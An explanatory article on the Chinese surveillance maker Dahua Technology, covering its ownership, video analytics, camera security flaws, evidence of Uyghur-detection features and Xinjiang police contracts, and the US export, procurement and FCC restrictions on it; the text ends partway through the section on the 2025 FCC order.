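# Dahua Technology: AI surveillance, Uyghur detection and US sanctions

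## The company, its cameras and their security flaws

Dahua Technology is a Chinese manufacturer of surveillance cameras, video recorders and software that analyzes the footage. It is based in Hangzhou, in Zhejiang province, and its shares trade on the Shenzhen stock exchange. It has long been the world's second-largest video surveillance company by revenue, after Hikvision, which is based in the same district of Hangzhou. In 2024 the two companies together supplied about 40% of the world's surveillance cameras. Dahua is controversial partly because outside researchers have found documents and code for software that labels faces as Uyghur. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority in China's western region of Xinjiang, where Dahua also held police contracts. Its devices have also had serious security flaws, and several Western governments worry about who could watch through them. The United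 States has restricted Dahua on both grounds.

### From video recorders to police contracts

Fu Liquan, Dahua's founder, started out as a technician in a local state-owned electronics factory. He went into business in 1993 and set up Dahua in March 2001, according to the directors chapter, *董事及高級管理層* (2026), of the draft prospectus of Huaray, a Dahua subsidiary. Fu has chaired Dahua since then. He was also its president until January 2026, except between 2017 and 2020.

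Fu's first research team came from the same state factory, according to *Upgrading Big Brother* (Huang and Tsai, 2021), a history of the industry that draws on 91 interviews with entrepreneurs, officials, retired police cadres and researchers. When Dahua started, companies in Guangdong province held nearly 70% of the Chinese market, and most of them made cheap equipment for shops, offices and apartment blocks. Fu sought public institutions as customers. Prisons and state banks were then using digital video recorders built around plug-in computer cards, and Fu thought he could replace them with something more reliable. In 2002 Dahua launched an embedded recorder, a self-contained box that stored video from eight cameras. A 16-camera version followed a year later. A police engineer in Guangdong told Huang and Tsai that Dahua, and then Hikvision, were for a while the only suppliers whose 16-camera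 recorders delivered the images the police wanted.

By the time Dahua went public in Shenzhen in 2008, the Chinese police had become a very large customer. The Safe Cities program began in 2005, the national Skynet camera network followed in the 2010s, and a later program, Sharp Eyes, extended public surveillance to towns and villages. Huang and Tsai cite an estimate that government purchases make up nearly 60% of the revenue of China's surveillance equipment companies.

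Huang and Tsai argue that Beijing did not pick Dahua as a national champion. On their account, the provincial government hardly noticed the industry until it had taken off, and Hikvision and Dahua already ranked among the world's top security companies by 2010, before Sharp Eyes. The police bought Samsung, Sony and other foreign brands until the Hangzhou companies could match them, and developed a firm preference for domestic equipment only after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying in 2013. The claim that police forces bought purely on quality warrants some caution, because it comes largely from the officials who did the buying. Still, the state seems to have shaped Dahua mainly as a customer. The company studied the blueprints for public surveillance platforms and built to those specifications.

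### Who owns Dahua

At the end of 2025, Fu held 31.15% of the shares and his wife, Chen Ailing, held 2.17%, for a total of 33.32%, according to the summary of Dahua's annual report (大华股份, *2025 年年度报告摘要*, 2026). The largest state shareholder was China Mobile, the state telephone company, with 8.92%. It became a shareholder through a $740 million issue of new stock in 2023.

Published figures for the total state share include 11.67% and 13.3%. The lower figure adds China Mobile's 8.8% stake in 2023 to the stakes two other state investors held at the end of 2020. These were Central Huijin, part of China's sovereign wealth fund, with 1.05%, and China Galaxy Securities, with 1.82%. At the end of 2025, neither was among the ten largest shareholders, the smallest of which held 0.78%. China Securities Finance, a state-backed lender to stockbrokers, was in the top ten with 1.21%, although Dahua classes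 it as a non-state holder. Together, it and China Mobile held 10.13%. The total state share could be higher, because smaller state holdings may fall outside the top ten.

A third of the shares is usually enough to control a company when the other holders are scattered. Huaray's draft prospectus treats this stake as a controlling one. Its chapter on major shareholders, *主要股東* (2026), lists Fu and Chen as holding Dahua's Huaray shares through a corporation they control.

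Hikvision looks similar from the outside, but the Chinese state is its controlling shareholder and can appoint its managers. The central government holds about 39% of the company through China Electronics Technology Group, a state conglomerate with a large defense business. Hikvision's longtime chief, Hu Yangzhong, came from one of that group's research institutes. The state lacks this control at Dahua but still has a good deal of influence through government purchases, regulators, a minority stake and the company's Communist Party committee, whose secretary is Fu. Dahua has also relied more on foreign buyers, earning 38% of its revenue abroad in 2016, compared with 29% for Hikvision.

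Dahua now sells in more than 180 countries and territories. It sells professional surveillance equipment, and home cameras under the Imou brand. It also controls Huaray, a maker of industrial cameras and factory robots, which it plans to list in Hong Kong.

### How a video frame becomes an alert

A surveillance camera may produce 25 images a second, and nobody will ever look at most of them. Analytics software picks out the few that someone might want to see.

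A detection network scans the frame and draws a box around each face, body and vehicle, without yet identifying anyone. The software follows each box from frame to frame, so that it counts each pedestrian only once, and keeps the sharpest picture of the face. That picture can then go through face recognition, attribute analytics or both.

Face recognition matches the face to a particular person's stored record. A neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, called an embedding. Developers train the network so that two photographs of one person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. The system then compares the new embedding *x* with the embedding *g* of every person on a watchlist, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

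similarity = (*x* · *g*) / (|*x*| |*g*|)

If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the system reports a match. A lower threshold catches more of the people on the list, and also more strangers who happen to resemble them. The length of the list matters just as much. Suppose the chance of a false match is one in a million per comparison and the list has 10,000 faces. Each passer-by then has roughly a 1% chance of setting off a false alert, and a station with 50,000 passengers a day would produce about 500 of them. (The numbers are made up, but the arithmetic applies to any watchlist system.)

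Attribute analytics sorts the face or body into categories and does not identify anyone. The network gives each category a score *z*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(category *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The software records the most probable category, for instance "glasses" or "no glasses".

By 2018, Dahua was selling a single camera that both matched faces against a watchlist and sorted them by attributes. SDM Magazine's *Dahua Technology Enters the Artificial Intelligence Arena* (2018) reported that the camera held up to 10,000 face images in five separate libraries and needed no server. Suggested watchlist entries included known criminals, suspended students and "disgruntled persons". The camera also sorted faces by age, gender, glasses, mask, mustache and five expressions, including "sad" and "rage", which the article presented as a way to profile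 a shop's customers. The article relayed the company's description and gave no error rates. The expression labels are especially doubtful, since "sad" means only that a face resembles faces someone once marked as sad.

Alongside the video, the recorder stores the time, camera, attributes and perhaps the embedding for each person. An operator can search this data in seconds instead of watching hours of footage. An alert is a search that runs continuously, such as one for "anyone on list B at the north gate". Any stored attribute can therefore be used to filter a search or trigger an alert, which makes the list of attributes much more important than it may seem in a product brochure.

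Developers have to add ethnicity classification to face recognition deliberately. A recognition network is trained on many photographs grouped by person, without ethnic labels. An ethnicity classifier also needs someone to choose the ethnic categories and label a large set of faces with them. A small classifier built on a recognition network's embeddings needs far fewer examples, because the embeddings capture facial features that correlate with ancestry, but those examples must still be labeled. A working ethnicity function is therefore evidence of a decision to build one, whereas a field called "ethnicity" in a piece of code shows only that a programmer provided a place for that information.

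### The Xinghan models

Dahua's newest software is built on a family of large models called Xinghan, first released in 2023. The company describes three series: V for vision, M for combining images with text, and L for language.

The V models now analyze several frames in sequence instead of one at a time. Dahua says they extend detection range at perimeters by more than 50% and cut false alarms for smoke and fire by over 80%. They can also spot illegal parking without an operator first drawing the no-parking zone. The M models recognize 12 kinds of complex behavior, including fighting, carrying a weapon and holding up a banner, and they find people or objects in footage from a typed description. The L models answer questions, break a request into steps and carry out the steps through other software. Dahua has also compressed its models to run on cameras with modest AI chips that perform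 about two trillion operations a second.

These figures come from Dahua, and most are improvements over an unstated baseline. A camera that used to raise 50 false fire alarms a day would still raise 10 after an 80% cut. For public security, Dahua says accuracy is more than 20% higher than with its smaller models, but it provides no test set that outsiders could use to check this.

Traffic police can set up monitoring for a type of offense by typing one sentence. Universities can get early warnings about students who drop out of contact, keep unusual hours or often turn up in sensitive areas. Hospitals can identify arriving "key persons" (重点人员), a phrase Chinese police use for people they want to monitor.

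Typed search also weakens the point about labeled data. The model learns from huge numbers of pictures with accompanying text, so it can respond to descriptions that no engineer set up as categories. Investigators could look for an ethnicity field in the code of older software, but a system that takes text queries may not have one. The results of typing an ethnic group's name depend on the training data and any filters the company has added. Dahua's account of the Xinghan models does not discuss either.

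### Security flaws

A network camera is a small computer that many owners connect to the internet and then forget about for years. In September 2016, attackers used a botnet, a large group of hijacked devices, to flood the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with traffic. It was the largest attack of its kind up to then. The internet provider Level 3 Communications found that the most common devices in the botnet were Dahua cameras and recorders, including some that other companies sold under their own brands. A flaw in most of Dahua's cameras at the time let outsiders take full control of them.

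The often-cited figure of nearly one million infected Dahua devices looks unreliable as a count of Dahua's own hardware. Level 3 called Dahua's products the most common in the botnet, which means other makes were infected too. The relabeled units make the count even less certain.

The most serious accusation came in March 2017, when security researchers working for an unnamed Fortune 500 company reported that someone without an account could retrieve stored usernames and scrambled passwords from many Dahua cameras and recorders. They called this a backdoor, which normally means a way in that was built deliberately. They also said that someone had used it on the Fortune 500 company's network and that data had gone out through the firewall to China. Dahua released new firmware for 11 products. The researchers then reported that the same flaw remained in a different part of the code, and accused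 Dahua of deliberate deception.

In September 2021 Dahua acknowledged further flaws that let attackers bypass the login check on more than 30 device models. In 2023 the BBC program *Panorama* asked IPVM, a US research and trade publication on video surveillance, to try to break into a Dahua camera in a live demonstration. IPVM got in and could listen to the room through the camera. Dahua had issued a fix after learning of the flaw, but it protects only the devices whose owners install it. The owner of a relabeled camera may not know that a warning from Dahua applies to it.

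Dahua says it has changed its security practices. 大华股份 describes a dedicated network security institute, automated scanning of source code, a response team that takes reports from outside researchers, and public advisories once a fix is ready. Newer devices check their software for tampering at startup and reject firmware from unauthorized sources. Dahua also holds several international security certifications. These measures are standard good practice and probably reduce the number of bugs, but a certificate covers particular products or procedures and cannot show that a new camera is free of flaws.

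These flaws do not by themselves prove that the Chinese state has a deliberate way into Dahua's cameras. Anyone who found the 2016, 2021 and 2023 flaws could use them, including criminals, and products from many manufacturers have had similar ones. The 2017 case is stronger evidence, because the researchers alleged both intent and traffic to China. But a flaw can survive a patch because of poor programming, and a camera may contact a Chinese server for an update or a cloud service. Evidence of what the data contained, who received it and who ordered the code would help establish state access, but the public allegations do not settle those questions.

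A government choosing cameras for a ministry has less need of proof that Dahua left a flaw on purpose, because Chinese intelligence could exploit an unpatched flaw as easily as anyone else, whether or not it was deliberate. The firmware checks do not remove the concern either. They keep strangers from installing software on a camera, but the manufacturer can still do so, and a customer worried about Beijing is worried about what the manufacturer would do under its orders.

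## Ethnicity detection and the Xinjiang contracts

Chinese police were asking for software that picks out Uyghurs about three years before outsiders found signs of it in Dahua's code. In 2017 the Ministry of Public Security drafted a standard for face recognition in surveillance systems. Its list of face attributes included "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)", according to *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (2021), a report that Conor Healy, IPVM's government director, gave to an unofficial tribunal in London. The ministry never published the draft. IPVM had already drawn attention to it, but Healy does not claim to know whether that was the reason.

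### What the police asked for

GA/T 1400.3, a published national police standard from 2017, lists "ethnicity" and "skin color" among personal attributes but does not single out any group. Henan province and the city of Shenzhen have standards with similar provisions. The "T" marks a standard as recommended, though a supplier of the documents told IPVM that companies should treat such standards as mandatory. A buyer can also make a standard binding by writing it into a contract. Avi Asher-Schapiro reported in *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs* that a small housing project in Beijing did this in November 2020, requiring its camera suppliers to meet a standard that allows sorting by skin tone, ethnicity and hairstyle.

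Healy places one of the local standards, DB4403/T 43, in Xinjiang, which looks like a mistake. The digits in a local standard's code identify the place that issued it, and 4403 is Shenzhen. The same prefix appears on the cover of the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's *Security Requirements for Parking Lots* (2020). IPVM examined standards from both Shenzhen and Xinjiang, according to Asher-Schapiro, so Healy may have conflated two documents. The request Healy describes, for a 0-to-100 score of how likely a person is to belong to a particular ethnic group, may have come from Shenzhen, a rich coastal city on the opposite side of the country from Xinjiang.

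Several local governments outside Xinjiang explicitly asked for software that could identify Uyghurs. Healy quotes a tender from Yulin, in Guangxi, for face analysis that could tell Uyghurs from Han, China's majority group. A project in Gansu called for automatic labels for the same two groups, and one in Suqian, in Jiangsu, called for software that could pick out Uyghurs among passers-by. A police database could have an ethnicity field without such software, because identity cards show which of China's 56 officially recognized ethnic groups each citizen belongs to. But Bresee, another Chinese face recognition company, said on its website that the ethnicity code in these standards was for tracking Uyghurs and Tibetans, according to an IPVM passage quoted in Techdirt's *China Pushing Explicitly-Biased Facial Recognition Standards*.

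The tenders are good evidence of demand, but they do not identify Dahua as the supplier or establish that the software worked. Greg Walton, a researcher who studies live Chinese police databases, told Asher-Schapiro that many already have fields for race and skin color, but police do not always fill them in.

### Dahua's part in writing the standards

IPVM identified Dahua, Hikvision and a third camera maker, Uniview, as co-authors of GA/T 1400.3, according to Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu*. Dahua called reports that it had helped draft standards for detecting ethnic groups "false" and told Asher-Schapiro that it "was not involved in creating the database section" that mentions them. This defense is odd because GA/T 1400.3 is itself the database part of a larger standard. Dahua may have worked on other pages of it,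 but drafting credits do not record who wrote which line.

Dahua's name also appears on newer standards. One is the Shaanxi Administration for Market Regulation's *Specification for Objects Attribute Description of Public Safety Video Analysis* (2024), which the provincial police proposed and which took effect that October. The foreword lists Dahua among 12 drafting organizations. A table sets out what the software should record about each face. Gender, age range, hairstyle and the presence of a beard are required, while an ethnicity code and a choice of eight beard styles are optional. The ethnicity field is misspelled "EthicCode", the same name that Bresee used in its explanation.

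This is better evidence than the 2017 credit because anyone can read the table. The identity card explanation is also weaker here, since the standard specifically covers attributes obtained by analyzing video. Still, the field is optional, so the standard does not require Dahua to build a classifier for it.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Technical requirements for video and image information integrated application system* (2025), a national standard for police video systems, took effect in May 2026. Dahua is again among the drafters. The standard incorporates the official list of codes for China's ethnic groups, which suggests that records in these systems can include ethnicity. The inclusion of the list does not show whether an officer, an identity database or a camera supplies that information.

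Dahua has also tried to shape standards abroad. In December 2019, the Financial Times obtained leaked documents in which Dahua, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. According to the South China Morning Post article *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, the proposals covered face recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. Developing countries often adopt the agency's standards as policy, so companies that write them can gain an advantage in those markets. Seeking that advantage is ordinary commercial behavior, and a proposal on face recognition is not in itself evidence of ethnicity detection.

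### The Uyghur label in the code

In November 2020 the engineer Serge Bazanski found the line "EM_NATION_TYPE_UYGUR = 1" in Dahua's software development kit (SDK), the code and documentation that other programmers use to work with its products. The line is part of a list of named values, so a device can send the number 1 with a picture of a face and the receiving program will read the 1 as "Uyghur".

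The Los Angeles Times reported in *Major camera company can sort people by race* (2021) that Dahua had posted the code publicly on GitHub and took it down soon after Bazanski tweeted about it. Chinascope, a site that follows Chinese affairs, relayed IPVM's account that material on Dahua's website disappeared about 30 minutes after IPVM asked about it. Dahua then told the South China Morning Post that it did not sell products with an "ethnicity-focused recognition function".

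The label is stronger evidence than an empty ethnicity field, because somebody at Dahua chose to give Uyghurs their own numbered category. It does not prove that any camera could identify Uyghurs correctly, or at all, since programmers sometimes define values for features that never ship. The quick deletion is suspicious but hardly decisive, as a company might also rush to remove an embarrassing leftover.

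### The police documents

IPVM found documents for Heart of City, Dahua's smart-city and policing platform, on Dahua's product support site and shared screenshots with the Los Angeles Times. In a document from December 2019, Dahua offers police "real-time Uyghur warnings", and the phrase appears again in one from March 2020. Both are later than October 2019, when the United States put Dahua on the Entity List, its export blacklist, over Xinjiang.

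An internal test report from March 2019 may be the most important document in the set. Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police* reports that a warning for "non-local Uyghurs" passed the test. Companies do not usually run acceptance tests on features they have not built. But the pass could mean only that an alert appeared when a tester entered a face already marked as Uyghur, not that the software could recognize Uyghurs in a crowd.

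The documents allow a fairly good reconstruction of how the alert would work:

1. A camera or server finds a face in the video and runs attribute analytics on it. Ordinary equipment is not enough. The devices must "support reporting Uighur attributes", in the Los Angeles Times's translation.
2. The device sends the picture and the attribute to Heart of City, presumably with the time and place.
3. Heart of City checks the attribute against its alert rules. If the label is "Uyghur", it can send a report to the police without anyone having looked at the video.
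4. Officers can pull up other pictures of the same or a similar face, and so trace where the person has been before they know the person's name.

A face does not show where a person lives, so the "non-local" version would probably have to match the face to a resident register or treat anyone missing from the local register as an outsider.

The March 2020 document also has a category for "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations". Healy does not know how the police would decide who belongs in it, but cites reports that a full beard, owning knives or going to a mosque can be enough. No face classifier could detect an inclination, so the category looks like a watchlist that officers fill by hand, with face recognition then used to find the people on it.

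Dahua did not answer questions from the Los Angeles Times before publication. In a later statement, it denied providing ethnicity detection "in such regional markets", according to *Dahua's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan* (Setiwaldi, 2023), a briefing for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group. This denial is narrower than the one in November 2020 because it leaves open whether Dahua provides ethnicity detection elsewhere.

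The documents show that Dahua offered the alert function to police and tested some form of it, but whether any police force switched it on remains unknown. The Los Angeles Times could not confirm that the features were in real use, and the Biometric Update headline that Dahua's systems "sent" warnings goes beyond what the documents prove.

Other companies also worked on Uyghur detection. Healy describes a January 2018 report on a joint test by Huawei and the face recognition company Megvii, in which a "Uyghur alarm" also passed, and an Alibaba guide for programmers with a field for whether a face is Uyghur. An innocent explanation of Dahua's documents is less likely because several competitors were building the same unusual feature for the same customer.

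### How often would the alerts be right?

There are no known accuracy figures for Dahua's Uyghur detection. The nearest comparison is a Hikvision camera that IPVM found advertised as at least 90% accurate. That claim covered several attributes, including ethnicity, sex, glasses and masks, so the figure for ethnicity alone could be quite different.

Even 90% would be poor in most of China. Let *b* be the share of passers-by who are Uyghur, *s* the share of Uyghurs the software labels correctly, and *c* the share of everyone else it correctly leaves alone. Then:

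share of alerts that are correct = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*))

Suppose 50,000 people pass through a station in a day and 50 of them are Uyghur. If the software is right 90% of the time for both groups, it raises 45 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alerts are correct. At 99% accuracy the share rises only to about 9%. (These inputs are invented too.)

The system could still do harm. Police could use it to decide whom to stop, and most of the 50 Uyghurs would set it off every time they caught a train. In a county where nearly everybody is Uyghur, the basic alert would go off all day and give the police little useful information. The function is most useful where Uyghurs are rare, which fits the tenders from Guangxi, Jiangsu and Gansu. In Xinjiang, the "non-local" version would be more useful than the basic alert.

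### Race and skin color

The Los Angeles Times also reported that SmartPSS, Dahua's desktop program for reviewing footage, had a "race" filter for some users. Daniel Lewkovitz, who runs an Australian security company, found it while searching video to help police with a criminal case. The filter, unlike the Uyghur alert, had therefore reached at least one customer outside China. An archived SDK had matching values for "yellow", "black" and "white". The menu option does not prove that connected cameras could supply the data.

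In October 2022 IPVM found four camera models on Dahua's website whose specifications listed "race", "skin color" and "Xinjiang/Tibet" as facial attributes, as Donald Maye and Charles Rollet reported in *Dahua Race and Skin Color Analytic Cameras*. This time Dahua accepted that the text was genuine. It thanked IPVM for pointing out an "error" in the documentation, according to Biometric Update's *Surprises in China's ongoing biometric surveillance of its Uyghurs*, and later called the material outdated. The two explanations differ, since an outdated specification may once have been accurate.

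Dahua gave its fullest answer later that month, in a statement on its US website. It divided recognition technology into two sets. One detects generic things such as eyeglasses or motorcycles. The other infers a person's attributes, among which Dahua discussed skin color and ethnicity. It acknowledged that "our engineers did conduct related research in the past", supposedly to make AI more accurate and widely applicable. But it said it had never provided such technology to any customer "for the purpose of racial or ethnic identification".

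The admission matters because Dahua had previously denied selling the function without mentioning that it had worked on it. The denial is also limited to purpose, so it would still be true if Dahua had shipped a classifier for some other stated purpose. Elsewhere in the statement, Dahua said more categorically that it never had sold and never would sell any product "targeting a specific racial or ethnic group". That is difficult to reconcile with a feature called "real-time Uyghur warnings", unless Dahua wrote the manuals and ran the test but never delivered the product.

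IPVM disputed that last possibility in an open letter to Dahua's employees, counting three product categories (cameras, servers and the SDK) in which Dahua had specified ethnic or racial tracking. It argued that a manufacturer that specifies a function in public documentation intends to deliver it, whether or not it works well. This seems right as a rule of thumb. One stray line could be an accident, but the same accident in three kinds of product is much less likely. The argument supports an intention to sell the function, but it doesn't show whether anyone used it.

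In July 2023 IPVM reported that Dahua was selling cameras with skin color analytics in Germany, France and the Netherlands, and that a guide to one of its software platforms listed the skin color types as "yellow", "black" and "white". VOA's *Chinese surveillance firm selling cameras with 'skin color analytics'* (2023) confirmed the list on Dahua's Chinese website. Dahua replied that identifying "general categories of skin color is a basic feature of a smart security solution", like identifying height or hair color. Nine months earlier it had described skin color, along with ethnicity, as a sensitive attribute that its engineers had only researched.

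Rollet told VOA that skin color detection is unusual in the industry, and that shadows or night filming can lead a camera to misclassify people. The comparison with hair color has some merit, since a witness may well describe a suspect's skin, but a skin color filter also lets an operator find footage of every Black person who passed a building that week, with no suspect in mind.

IPVM's *Dahua Specifies Uyghur Man Whose Religion is Islam In Community Security API* reports that an example in Dahua's programming guide for a residential security platform describes a resident who is Uyghur, male and Muslim. The example adds little to the case that Dahua's cameras detect Uyghurs, because a camera cannot see religion and a person or another database must enter it. But it suggests that Dahua expected housing managers to keep records of their residents' ethnicity and religion, and that whoever wrote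 the example thought a Uyghur Muslim was a natural choice.

### The Xinjiang contracts

The evidence for Dahua's work in Xinjiang is much firmer, because it comes largely from tenders and the company's own announcements. Dahua won five large government surveillance projects there, worth nearly $1 billion in all, according to IPVM's *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance* (2018). Setiwaldi lists the locations as Yarkant, Qiemo, Khotan, Kashgar and Shihezi. (Some accounts give $1 billion as the total for Dahua and Hikvision together, but IPVM's figure is for Dahua alone.)

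The Yarkant contract was by far the largest, at $686 million. That was roughly $807 for each of the county's approximately 850,000 residents, or $81 a year over the ten-year contract. The work included a video-sharing network, equipment for crowded areas, "rural stability infrastructure" and convenience police stations, which are small posts that the Xinjiang authorities built by the thousand. Dahua may not have been paid the full contract price. In late 2018 it reported that a government crackdown on debt had halted the project about halfway through construction.

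In Qiemo, Dahua and a local company, Leon Technology, won a $61 million project for police stations, checkpoints and data centers. The tender also specified mobile WiFi sniffers. Phones and laptops broadcast an identifying number called a MAC address when they look for a network, and a sniffer records the addresses of nearby devices. If one address keeps turning up at the same times and places as one face, the phone probably belongs to that person. Police can then track the person by phone when their face is covered, or by face when their phone isn't detected.

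Both contracts required Dahua to build the system in a year, run it for nine and then hand it to the authorities. In one of its main defenses, recorded by Setiwaldi, Dahua has called its technology "neutral" and said that it is not responsible for how customers use it. Although that position is reasonable for a firm that sells cameras through a distributor, it is far less persuasive for one that agreed to operate a county's police surveillance for nine years.

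Dahua's founder, Fu, told a conference in Urumqi in 2016 that the company had more than 150 sales and service staff in Xinjiang. The next year he attended the groundbreaking of a Dahua industrial park in the city of Changji, which local media expected to do "customized research and development" for Xinjiang's security needs. By 2021 Dahua had five subsidiaries in the region, all paying a reduced tax rate of 15%.

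Two more serious charges against Dahua remain unproven: that it directly supplied Xinjiang's detention camps, and that it directly supplied the region's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). The authorities detained up to a million people, mostly Uyghurs, in what they called re-education camps. IJOP is a police system that combines data from many sources and flags people for investigation or detention. In 2018, IPVM found that Hikvision had won contracts for at least two camps and was helping to build IJOP, but found no evidence that Dahua supplied either one directly. Healy's 2021 report and Setiwaldi's 2023 briefing do not identify such a contract either, though Setiwaldi states that police across the region use Dahua cameras to target Uyghurs for detention and arrest.

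An indirect link to IJOP is quite plausible. Human Rights Watch has described WiFi sniffers as one of the system's sources, and Dahua's Qiemo contract included them. The police are also unlikely to have built a regional data platform that left out the counties Dahua had wired. But this is an inference about how the police shared data, and no published record traces a detention to a Dahua camera. Nor has anyone shown that the Uyghur alerts in Heart of City ran on the Xinjiang networks. The evidence for the alerts comes from different documents than the evidence for the contracts, though accounts of Dahua often combine the two.

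In December 2024 Dahua told the Shenzhen stock exchange that it and its subsidiaries would terminate or leave five projects in Xinjiang, as Reuters reported in *China's Dahua Technology to exit projects in Xinjiang*. Some had already ended early, but others were still operating more than five years after the United States had blacklisted the company. Dahua gave no reason. Hikvision had announced its exit from five Xinjiang contracts earlier that month, also without explanation, so the two companies may have been responding to the same pressure. Sanctions are an obvious possible cause, and money is another, given the halt at Yarkant and the filing's mention of "debt resolution". Under the original terms the systems would eventually have passed to the local authorities anyway, so the cameras may well still be running under other management.

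## How the US restrictions work

Three separate sets of US rules restrict what companies may supply to Dahua, what the federal government may buy or pay for, and which Dahua cameras anyone may import or sell. The first set is based on Dahua's work in Xinjiang, while the other two are based on the fear that China could use the cameras to spy. The United States has never banned Dahua's cameras outright. A shopkeeper who owns one, for example, may keep using it and, depending on the model, may still buy another.

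### The Entity List

On October 9, 2019, the Commerce Department put Dahua on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods. The rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, added 28 parties: Xinjiang's public security bureau, 18 city and county police bureaus beneath it, the Xinjiang Police College and eight companies. The other seven companies were Hikvision, the face recognition firms Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu, the speech recognition company iFlytek, the digital forensics company Meiya Pico, and Yixin Science and Technology. (The Los Angeles Times put Huawei in the same batch, but Commerce had listed Huawei in May 2019, mainly over alleged dealings with Iran.)

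A committee of officials from several departments decides who goes on the list. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a party is acting against US national security or foreign policy. In this case it cited human rights abuses in China's campaign of repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It did not have to prove this in court or publish its evidence on each company. Dahua's contracts in Xinjiang are therefore much stronger evidence of what it did there than the listing is.

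Anyone sending Dahua an item covered by US export rules needs a license, even for ordinary goods that other Chinese buyers can get without one. The rules cover American chips, software and technology anywhere in the world, so they apply to a distributor in Singapore as well as a chipmaker in California. They also cover some foreign products with enough controlled American content. The Commerce Department presumes that it will refuse a license, except for a few items it considers case by case, such as protective gear and detectors for chemicals, radiation and explosives.

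The listing restricts only what Dahua can receive. It did not stop American distributors from importing Dahua cameras, and it did not freeze Dahua's funds. Dahua can also buy foreign chips that fall outside US export rules. In 2020 Commerce extended its controls on Huawei to many foreign chips made with American technology, but Dahua's 2019 listing did not include those broader controls.

### Section 889

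Congress had acted on security grounds more than a year before the Entity List decision. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for 2019, which became law in August 2018, names Huawei, ZTE, the radio maker Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, along with their subsidiaries and affiliates.

Since August 13, 2019, federal agencies may not buy these companies' covered equipment, or systems in which it is a substantial or essential part. A much broader ban took effect a year later, barring agencies from signing contracts with companies that use the equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. A firm that sells office chairs to the Army could lose the contract because of the cameras in its warehouse. This second ban covers the company that signs the contract but not its subcontractors' own cameras.

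Since August 13, 2020, recipients of federal grants and loans have also been barred from spending that money on covered equipment. A city can still buy Dahua cameras with local tax money, even if it receives federal grants for something else.

Congress covered Huawei and ZTE equipment generally, but it covered video equipment from Dahua, Hikvision and Hytera only when used for public safety, to secure government facilities, to watch over critical infrastructure or for other national security purposes. The D.C. Circuit explains these "covered uses" in *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. FCC* (2024). A contractor with a Dahua camera above its loading dock might argue that this is not a covered use, although replacing the camera would probably cost less than disputing the point.

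The Pentagon separately added Dahua to its list of Chinese military companies in October 2022 and kept it on the January 2025 edition.

### The Covered List and the freeze on new models

Section 889 does not restrict private buyers unless they want federal business. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used the same paragraph of the 2018 law to close much of that gap.

In March 2020, Congress required the FCC to publish a list of communications equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security, including any equipment that met the Section 889 definition. The FCC published this Covered List on March 12, 2021. It included Dahua's video equipment, but only for the uses covered by Section 889. At first, the listing only barred telephone and internet companies from spending FCC subsidies on Dahua equipment for those uses.

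The FCC had a much stronger tool in equipment authorization, the approval most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them. The program exists to prevent radio interference, since nearly every electronic device emits some radio energy. In June 2021 the FCC proposed to use it for national security too, by refusing to authorize anything on the Covered List.

Dahua and Hikvision opposed the proposal in formal comments, arguing that the FCC had no legal power to adopt it. In November 2021 Congress passed the Secure Equipment Act, which ordered the FCC to adopt the ban and identified the pending proposal by its docket number. The FCC adopted the ban a year later.

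The November 2022 order in practice blocked all new Dahua models, though it barred them only for covered uses, such as security at an air base. The FCC would not authorize any new model until it had approved a compliance plan showing how Dahua would keep its products away from those uses. Cameras need authorization whatever their intended use, so businesses such as bakeries could not buy new models either.

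The order left a large loophole because it kept existing authorizations in place. Dahua could go on selling every model the FCC had approved earlier, including to the police. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports tighter restrictions, later told the FCC that the older equipment was often "functionally identical" to the newer, banned models.

### Dahua and Hikvision in court

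The two companies' American subsidiaries challenged the order in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Motorola Solutions, which sells competing cameras, joined the case on the FCC's side.

Dahua and Hikvision argued that the FCC should never have put them on its Covered List, because their cameras were not "communications equipment" as the 2020 law defined it. The government answered that the companies had missed the 60-day deadline for objecting to the list. In April 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government, but for a different reason. The court reasoned that Congress plainly knew Dahua and Hikvision were on the list when it passed the Secure Equipment Act. By ordering the FCC to apply the ban to that list, Congress had ratified what was on it, even if the FCC had originally been wrong to include the two companies.

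The judges therefore never decided whether a security camera is communications equipment. They also did not weigh evidence about Dahua's cameras, because they deferred to Congress and the executive branch on the security risk. The ruling gives the ban a solid legal basis without establishing that the cameras are dangerous.

The companies did win on the meaning of "critical infrastructure". The FCC had included anything "connected to" 16 sectors of the economy, such as energy, food and commercial facilities, or to 55 functions that the government considers critical, such as supplying water. Dahua and Hikvision pointed out that this could cover coffee shops, apartment buildings, used car lots and dry cleaners. At the hearing, the FCC could not name any relevant infrastructure that the definition would exclude. The court threw out the FCC's definition and told it to define the term again.

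This victory probably did not help Dahua much, at least in the short run. The FCC said it could not review compliance plans until it had a new definition, and it took more than two years to adopt one. The freeze on new models continued in the meantime.

### The 2026 ban on older models

The FCC addressed the older models in its *Second Report and Order and Second Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, adopted on October 28, 2025. The order set up a way to stop imports and sales of a previously authorized device without revoking its authorization. Revocation could have left owners with cameras they could not legally operate.

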